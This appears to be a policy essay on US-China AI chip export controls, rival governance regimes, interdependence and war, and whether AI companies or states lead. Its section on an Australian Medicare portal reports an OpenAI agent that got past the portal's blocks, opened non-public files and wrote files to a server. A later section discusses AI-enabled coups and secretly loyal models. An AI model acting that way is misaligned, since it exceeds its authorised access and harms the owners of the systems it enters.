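By late 2025, some American officials had concluded that denying China chips altogether was speeding up its efforts to make its own. Their alternative, as Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes, was to sell China older chips and withhold the newest ones. Chinese developers would then keep depending on American technology but stay behind. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip one generation old, to approved Chinese customers.

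The formal rule of January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial for these chip exports to China with case-by-case review. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what a company sold to American customers, outside laboratories had to test the chips in the United States, and the government collected a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in* (2026). Buyers had to follow procedures to prevent unauthorised use. These conditions protected American supply and security but had little to do with making AI safe, and none of those listed required buyers to test their AI models for dangerous abilities.

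China's government did not want to depend on American chips. By May 2026, ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips but held back after guidance from Chinese officials, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. Officials reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States. Some sales went ahead, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from the H200 and related chips in the quarter to late October, but about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November, the day after the new rule on rented compute, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s.

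US policy on chip sales to China keeps changing. In April 2025, the United States blocked the H20, a weaker chip than the H200, then allowed it again that summer. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump has now suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Beijing's reluctance to accept H200s makes sense even if they are better than what Huawei can supply, because a Chinese company that plans its data centres around them could lose access if the policy changes again.

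### What the United States offers other countries

The American AI Exports Program is the US government's main attempt to lead by supplying AI to other countries. The government invites groups of companies to offer complete packages of chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications. At least 51% of the hardware's value should come from the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. Foreign companies can take part if they have no Chinese owners. Companies with approved packages may get export licences faster and receive help in seeking government finance.

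The AI Exports Program could make American leadership attractive to countries that cannot build their own AI systems. But Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against merely approving deals that companies would have made anyway. If that happens, the programme may add little to the world's supply of compute and give few governments a new reason to accept American rules. In mid-November, the administration was reportedly still preparing to name the participating companies.

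Packages that include models and security measures could also spread common safety standards, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how the Trump administration has pressed allies to regulate AI less. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed. Abiri argues that a country cannot gain lasting safety by regulating less, because rivals soon copy its advances and the dangers remain. The leader that Kindleberger's admirers hope for would instead pay for safety work that others could use.

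### Chinese and European rules

In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Its agreed aims are to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xi Jinping presented it as a response to developing countries' needs and offered them 5,000 training places over five years. He also objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security and put their own safety above others', an obvious reference to American chip controls.

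China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an attempt to shape rules outside the United Nations, although China says the UN should have the central role in governing AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the founding, which gave it some legitimacy. The published aims are broad, and a government gives up almost nothing by signing up to them. WAICO may appeal to countries that want a say in AI policy, but it is too early to tell whether members will accept its rules when they dislike them.

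The European Union has more demanding rules and much weaker AI companies. Its AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for others, and applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. About 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips could reach that threshold in a month.

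The EU can do this because companies want access to its roughly 450 million consumers. Companies often find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

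The European Union's AI Act shows that a government can set AI standards without leading in models. The Act is less useful for preventing war, because it exempts military and national security uses. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. If a few American models became indispensable, Europe would find it harder to threaten their owners with exclusion from its market.

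### How third countries have responded

Some countries have accepted strict American terms. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025, the US government allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. This is good evidence that supplying computing power with conditions attached can work, since both the concessions and the reward were substantial.

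Even friendly governments object when the rules seem arbitrary. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let 18 close allies buy chips freely while limiting sales to most other countries. Poland, a NATO member, protested at being left out of the group of 18. The Trump administration said that May that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

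The new rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the American government thinks companies there are likely to pass them on to others. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. The Commerce Department also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. A week earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their electricity use. That suggests Malaysia will cooperate, though perhaps more from fear of losing access to chips than from agreement with American aims.

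Indonesia and Brazil joined WAICO four months before the US chip rule appeared, so they were not responding to it. But their membership shows that two countries that need American chips are unwilling to leave AI rules to Washington. The United States is also seeking partners. Trump promoted AI cooperation with India, Australia and Japan the day after the rule appeared, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

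Other middle powers are trying to depend less on either leader. Segal reports that the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope to gain an advantage in some part of the AI supply chain, but doubts that they will become independent if the best models keep needing enormous amounts of money and compute. Many governments may therefore accept American control for now without being satisfied with it. They are too weak to challenge the United States, so in Organski's theory the danger of war still comes mainly from China.

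### Whether denial makes war more likely

Liberals usually argue that trade prevents war because fighting would destroy something valuable to both sides. Realists reply that trade makes states vulnerable to being cut off. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland argues that either can be right, depending on what leaders expect of future trade. A state that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace, but one that expects to lose vital imports also expects to decline, and may use force to prevent it.

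Copeland (August 2022) wrote in *When Trade Leads to War* that China relied on Taiwan for more than 90% of its high-tech chips, and that Chinese leaders might invade the island if they suspected that the United States was about to cut off their supply. He advised the Biden administration to assure Beijing that it would continue to receive Taiwanese chips, even if it could not buy the most advanced machines for making its own. Less than two months later, the administration restricted China's access to the chips most useful for AI.

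In the four years since, China has supported its own chipmakers and used its control of important minerals as leverage, but it has not attacked Taiwan. Before the November rule, the two governments had a tacit understanding that the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting the minerals. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But two days after the rule came out, Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen, which NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* interprets as an attempt to prevent further controls.

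This counts against a simple version of Copeland's theory, in which denying a state access leads quickly to force. A defender could answer that the controls had many gaps, so Chinese leaders never had to expect to be cut off completely. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are harder to explain if Beijing is desperate, but they fit the idea that a state afraid of being cut off tries to depend less on its supplier.

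The historical evidence for the theory is disputed. Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis and war between 1790 and 1991 and found support in 86.7% of the cases he used to test it. Benjamin Fordham is the harshest critic of Copeland's book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016). He points out that Copeland looked only at crises, wars and the years before them, and so left out long periods in which trade may have helped to keep the peace, such as between Britain and the United States after 1896. He also doubts that anyone could master the archives for so many cases.

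Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that studies of this kind do not explain how states' expectations arise from objective conditions. That makes the theory hard to use for prediction. It implies that some restriction on chips could push China toward war, but it does not identify which restriction would do so.

### The oil embargo of 1941

Japan is Copeland's most important example of denial. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in America, which in practice ended the oil shipments. Britain and the Dutch government in exile imposed similar measures. Japan's navy had enough oil for perhaps 18 months of war, so waiting would weaken it. In December, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and moved to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

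The embargo clearly influenced the timing of the war, but Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and had allied with Germany in 1940. The United States cut off the oil because Japan was already expanding by force. Fordham also points to Japan's domestic politics, where assassinations had helped remove moderate leaders. Those who remained chose a war that many of them expected to lose. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and that American policy over the previous two decades had helped make Japan dependent on American oil. If so, Beijing has reason to suspect any offer of older chips designed to keep it dependent.

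China's dependence on imported chips differs from Japan's dependence on imported oil in three ways. Data centres keep working after chip imports stop, whereas warships cannot sail without oil. China can also make AI chips, though worse ones, while Japan had little oil of its own and never made enough synthetic fuel. The third difference is that Japan could hope to capture the oil it lacked.

A rough example shows why that last difference matters. Suppose imports over the next decade would be worth 100 to a state if they continued and 40 if they were cut off. If the state thinks they will continue with probability *p*, peace is worth 40 + 60*p*. War loses the state 30 and captures the full 100 with probability *s*, and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 100*s* − 30. For oilfields, *s* might be 90%, which makes war worth 60, and the state fights if *p* is below one third. For chip factories,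 *s* might be 20%, which makes war worth −10, and the state does not fight, whatever the value of *p*.

### Taiwan's factories

Taiwan's chip factories would be very hard to capture in working order. They need foreign machines, spare parts, chemicals and thousands of specialists, and fighting could wreck them. Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips in 2019, according to an industry estimate. TSMC, which owns most of that capacity, now also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but American AI developers still rely heavily on its Taiwanese plants.

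People sometimes call Taiwan's chip factories a "silicon shield", because China would lose its own supply of chips if it attacked. Export controls weaken this protection, since the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it loses if the factories stop. The United States would still lose a great deal. A Chinese government that expected America to pull far ahead in AI might therefore see some benefit in stopping production for everyone. This would be an extremely expensive way to slow a rival, because the rest of China's trade would suffer too. *Mutually Assured Disruption* (2024) argues that economic interdependence is one major reason East Asia has had no war between states since 1979, though it acknowledges that this is hard to prove.

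Controls can therefore make the United States less afraid of losing its lead, by slowing China's rise, while giving China more reason to fear falling behind for good. The first effect matters because, in the bargaining model, a leader in decline is the hardest state to satisfy. A government could try to preserve that effect and limit the second by keeping its rules stable and saying openly what China could still buy.

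### The Baruch Plan

A leader could also offer to share control of its technology. The closest precedent is the plan that the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect every country. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had.

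The Baruch Plan built on a report by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Baruch added swift punishment for violators that no country could veto. At the end of 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse. It would have had to admit inspectors to a closed country and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to build more. The United States and its friends had a majority at the UN, so Soviet leaders expected them to control the new authority, and without a veto the Soviet Union could not have blocked decisions against it. In August 1945 Stalin had also ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and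 he had spies inside the American project, so he could expect the American monopoly to end soon.

The Soviet counter-proposal reversed the order. Every country would first promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy its stocks within three months. Arrangements for checking would come later, so the United States would have given up its bombs before it could know whether the Soviet Union was building any. This was the commitment problem again, since each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. Historians still disagree about whether either government seriously wanted an agreement, so the failure does not prove that a fairer plan would have failed too.

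An American offer to put superintelligence under international control would meet many of the same objections. China would not want to stop its most advanced projects and open its data centres while American companies kept their best models, and it would want a say in how the new authority made decisions. Chinese models are only months behind, so the technology on offer would also be less valuable to Beijing than the bomb was to Moscow.

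Computing power is easier to exchange in stages than atomic bombs were. The United States could sell a limited number of chips each quarter to Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors, while opening comparable American data centres to Chinese inspectors. Either side could stop if the other cheated, and neither would have to give up its whole programme first. The arrangement would work only if China wanted the chips, and its treatment of the H200 suggests it would ask for a more dependable supply than the United States has offered.

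## How the risk differs when the leader is a company

The American government owned the bombs that Baruch offered to give up in 1946, but private companies own the country's best AI models. Segal reports that the federal government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Theories of hegemony and power transition assume a leader with territory, an army and a government that can sign treaties, none of which an AI company has.

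### How long a company stays ahead

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and between then and June 2026 the top model changed 17 times. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*.

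In some of these changes, a company's new model replaced its own earlier one. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, six more models reached the top by June 2026, by the scores in Epoch AI's table. The leading company changed only twice, when Google overtook OpenAI in November and when OpenAI retook the lead in December. Anthropic would have taken the lead in February 2026, but OpenAI released a slightly higher-scoring model on the same day. Such small differences are weak evidence of which company leads. In June, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 161.3 and 161.0, and each score could be wrong by several points.

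All of these companies are American, so a rival government faces a steady American lead even though the leading company keeps changing. No company has led long enough to act as a hegemon, which needs years to make rules and get others to follow them.

A company with a short lead also can't do much for safety on its own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). That is longer than the median time a company holds the lead, so a company that waited alone could easily lose its lead before the wait ended. Turnover could slow, however, if AI speeds up research so much that the leading company pulls further ahead.

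### Who controls the company

The American government can try to control an AI company by buying from it, regulating it or owning it. So far it has relied mostly on buying. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The two later disagreed because the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, to keep its products out of Pentagon contracts.

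In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers "any person" who might manipulate a system, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was hostile. The appeals court accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

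In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems but not decide how Anthropic trains it. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic had the top public model that month, so the Pentagon was trying to do without its own country's best public model. In power transition theory, a state's power depends partly on how well its government can use the country's resources. A company's lead may therefore add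 less to American power than you would expect from its test scores, although the Pentagon can still buy from Anthropic's competitors.

The government has also asked the companies to police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is expected to do four things:

- monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking into other systems
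- have an internal team check that these controls work
- bring in an outside auditor or evaluator
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the controls

The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign, though their companies are among the five that own most of the world's AI compute. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method. An audit might help a company find its own mistakes, but would do little to reassure Beijing if the company could choose both the auditor and the tests.

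Regulation would go further. Amodei now wants the government to have the power to block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because smaller developers can't absorb the fixed costs of compliance as large laboratories can. The objection is serious if the rules cover small models as well as the most powerful ones. But a law like this would also enable the US government to keep a promise to another country about the pace of AI development. Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

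Some people want the state to own the companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that oligarchs should not control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer rejects government control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and points out that people have called for it in every major technological revolution. Nationalisation would give the government clear authority to stop a project or open it to foreign inspectors. It would also turn a commercial race into a national one, and Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to attack an openly national project.

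### Why rivals may see a company's lead as a state's

Chinese officials have good reasons to treat an American company's lead as America's. According to Segal, Anthropic's Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated the company a risk. Adevărul cites an Al Jazeera report that the United States also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a presidential directive about AI in national security has a section headed "Driving American AI Dominance".

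Segal describes the Communist Party as firmly in command of Chinese technology companies, even when their interests differ from the state's. Chinese officials used to that arrangement may assume that Washington could take command of American companies in a crisis. They might be right, since the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, though it is unclear whether he could use it to make a company remove a model's safeguards. Americans likewise assume that Beijing can command Chinese companies when the Pentagon links Alibaba and Tencent to the Chinese armed forces.

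The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is evidence that the company and the state are separate, but that separation gives China little protection. Even if Anthropic promised never to help attack China, the government could seize its models, change the law or buy from another company. Anthropic's directors and shareholders could also change their minds.

The court case makes it especially difficult to provide assurance by training models to respect other countries' sovereignty, as Patell and Guest suggest. The appeals court held that Claude could be a supply chain risk because its training might constrain military operations, even if Anthropic could not alter the model after delivery. If that ruling stands, the Pentagon could probably exclude a company for following Patell and Guest's advice and use a more obedient model instead.

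A state can sign a treaty, admit inspectors and pass laws that bind every company on its territory. Suppose China would be safe only if five American companies all held back, and each was 80% likely to do so, independently of the others. The chance that all five would hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a government could bind all five and was 80% likely to keep its word, the chance would be 80%. The US government does not yet have that power over its companies, so for now neither the government nor the companies can give China a strong assurance.

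### The Australian portal incident

A company's AI can also cause trouble between states without anyone intending it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines tried to get information from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The portal blocked some of its requests, but the agent found a way around the blocks and reached both public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

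OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the effect "relatively minor". But OpenAI discovered the incident only in August, during a review that followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the matter directly with Sam Altman and revealed it to reporters in New York two weeks after the email arrived.

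Australia is an American ally, and its government treated the incident as a company's failure. Chinese officials who found the same traces on one of their servers would have more reason to suspect espionage. OpenAI's agent had ignored a refusal, opened non-public files and left some of its own, and it came from a country that spies on China. OpenAI could say that nobody had told the agent to break in, but that wouldn't rule out espionage, because a spy agency would also deny ordering a break-in.

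A prompt warning would make an innocent explanation easier to believe. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental, and expect a quick warning after 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate intrusions. They should then put the chance that it was deliberate at about 11% if a quick warning arrives and about 82% if none does. These figures are only meant to illustrate how much harm 12 weeks of silence could do between rivals. The warning channel that Trump and Xi agreed on would not have helped in June or July, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agent had done.

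Russian coverage gives a little evidence of how a hostile government's media might present such an event. *Australian Prime Minister Says OpenAI Hacked Medicare* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, blamed the company and did not accuse the American government. It left out the assurances about patients' data that SBS News included in the summary of *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Sputnik might have been less restrained if the agent had entered a Russian system.

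International law offers some room to avoid a clash, because a state is normally responsible for a private company's acts only if it directed or controlled them, or later adopted them as its own. But governments sometimes take up private quarrels. In 1839, a British official in China persuaded merchants to hand over about 20,000 chests of opium to the Chinese authorities by promising that Britain would compensate them. The Chinese destroyed the opium, the merchants' loss became a claim by the British state, and Britain sent a fleet. If China retaliated against an American AI company for an intrusion, the US government might likewise treat the retaliation as an attack on the United States.

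### Seizing power at home

An AI company might also help someone take over its own country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power. The plotters might be company executives, military officers or a head of state. In the past, they would have needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. If a coup needs 30 people and each is 90% likely to cooperate, the chance that all of them do is about 4%. If AI can replace all but three of them, the chance rises to about 73%.

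A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. A company executive has no army, but might secretly train a model to be loyal to him. If the armed forces built their systems on that model, those systems would have the same hidden loyalty, and the model might pass it on to later models it helped develop. A small group could also gain sole use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. Segal warns that a laboratory with superintelligence could use such abilities to seize power.

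Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and current AI cannot run most of an army or a government, so the argument is about systems that might exist later. It still counts against nationalisation as a simple remedy, because giving a president control of the best AI would make a coup by a company executive harder but a coup by the president easier.

A takeover could unsettle other states. A ruler who no longer answered to courts or a legislature could more easily break the country's promises. During the coup, foreign governments might not know who controlled its nuclear weapons, as happened in August 1991, when plotters in Moscow cut Mikhail Gorbachev off from the Soviet nuclear command system. Foreign actors could also build a hidden loyalty into a country's military AI, and a government that discovered one might regard it as an act of war.

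Fear of a future coup would probably change a rival's calculations only modestly. In the earlier example, Chinese leaders saw a 25% chance that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and a 40% chance that it would then trample China, which made the overall danger 10%. Suppose they also saw a 20% chance that a dictator would control any such advantage, and thought a dictator 90% likely to trample them. The danger would rise to 12.5%. A coup already under way would be far more alarming, because they might have only days to decide what to do.

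Davidson and his co-authors want developers to audit models for secret loyalties, train them to refuse to help with coups, and share access to powerful AI among several institutions. The White House accord's outside auditors could look for such loyalties, but the accord singles out hacking and biological and chemical threats as dangers.

### The case for competing companies

Competition between companies may be a better safeguard than any of these controls. An executive who tried to seize power, or a president who tried to do so with one company's help, would face opponents with AI almost as good. People outside the leading companies could download open models only months behind. Companies can also restrain the state, as Anthropic tried to do when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

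Foreign governments might also find this reassuring, because a country that buys American AI is less exposed to any one supplier if several compete for its business. Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relations with the companies, foreign partners may come to mistrust American technology.

This argument is convincing about dominance by a single company and fairly strong about coups, but much weaker about American dominance. The leading companies are all subject to the same government, which could pass a law binding them or take them over. Chinese leaders may see the rivalry between these companies simply as a reason why American AI improves so fast. A company from another country sharing the lead would do more to prevent one state's dominance, but that has not happened on Epoch's index since 2023.

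Competition also protects against a takeover only while rivals stay close behind the leader. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that open models' average lag grew from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, but this change is too small to show a trend. If one company again led for a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, its rivals would be a much weaker check on it, because a year's lead now means a far larger gain in ability than it did in 2023.
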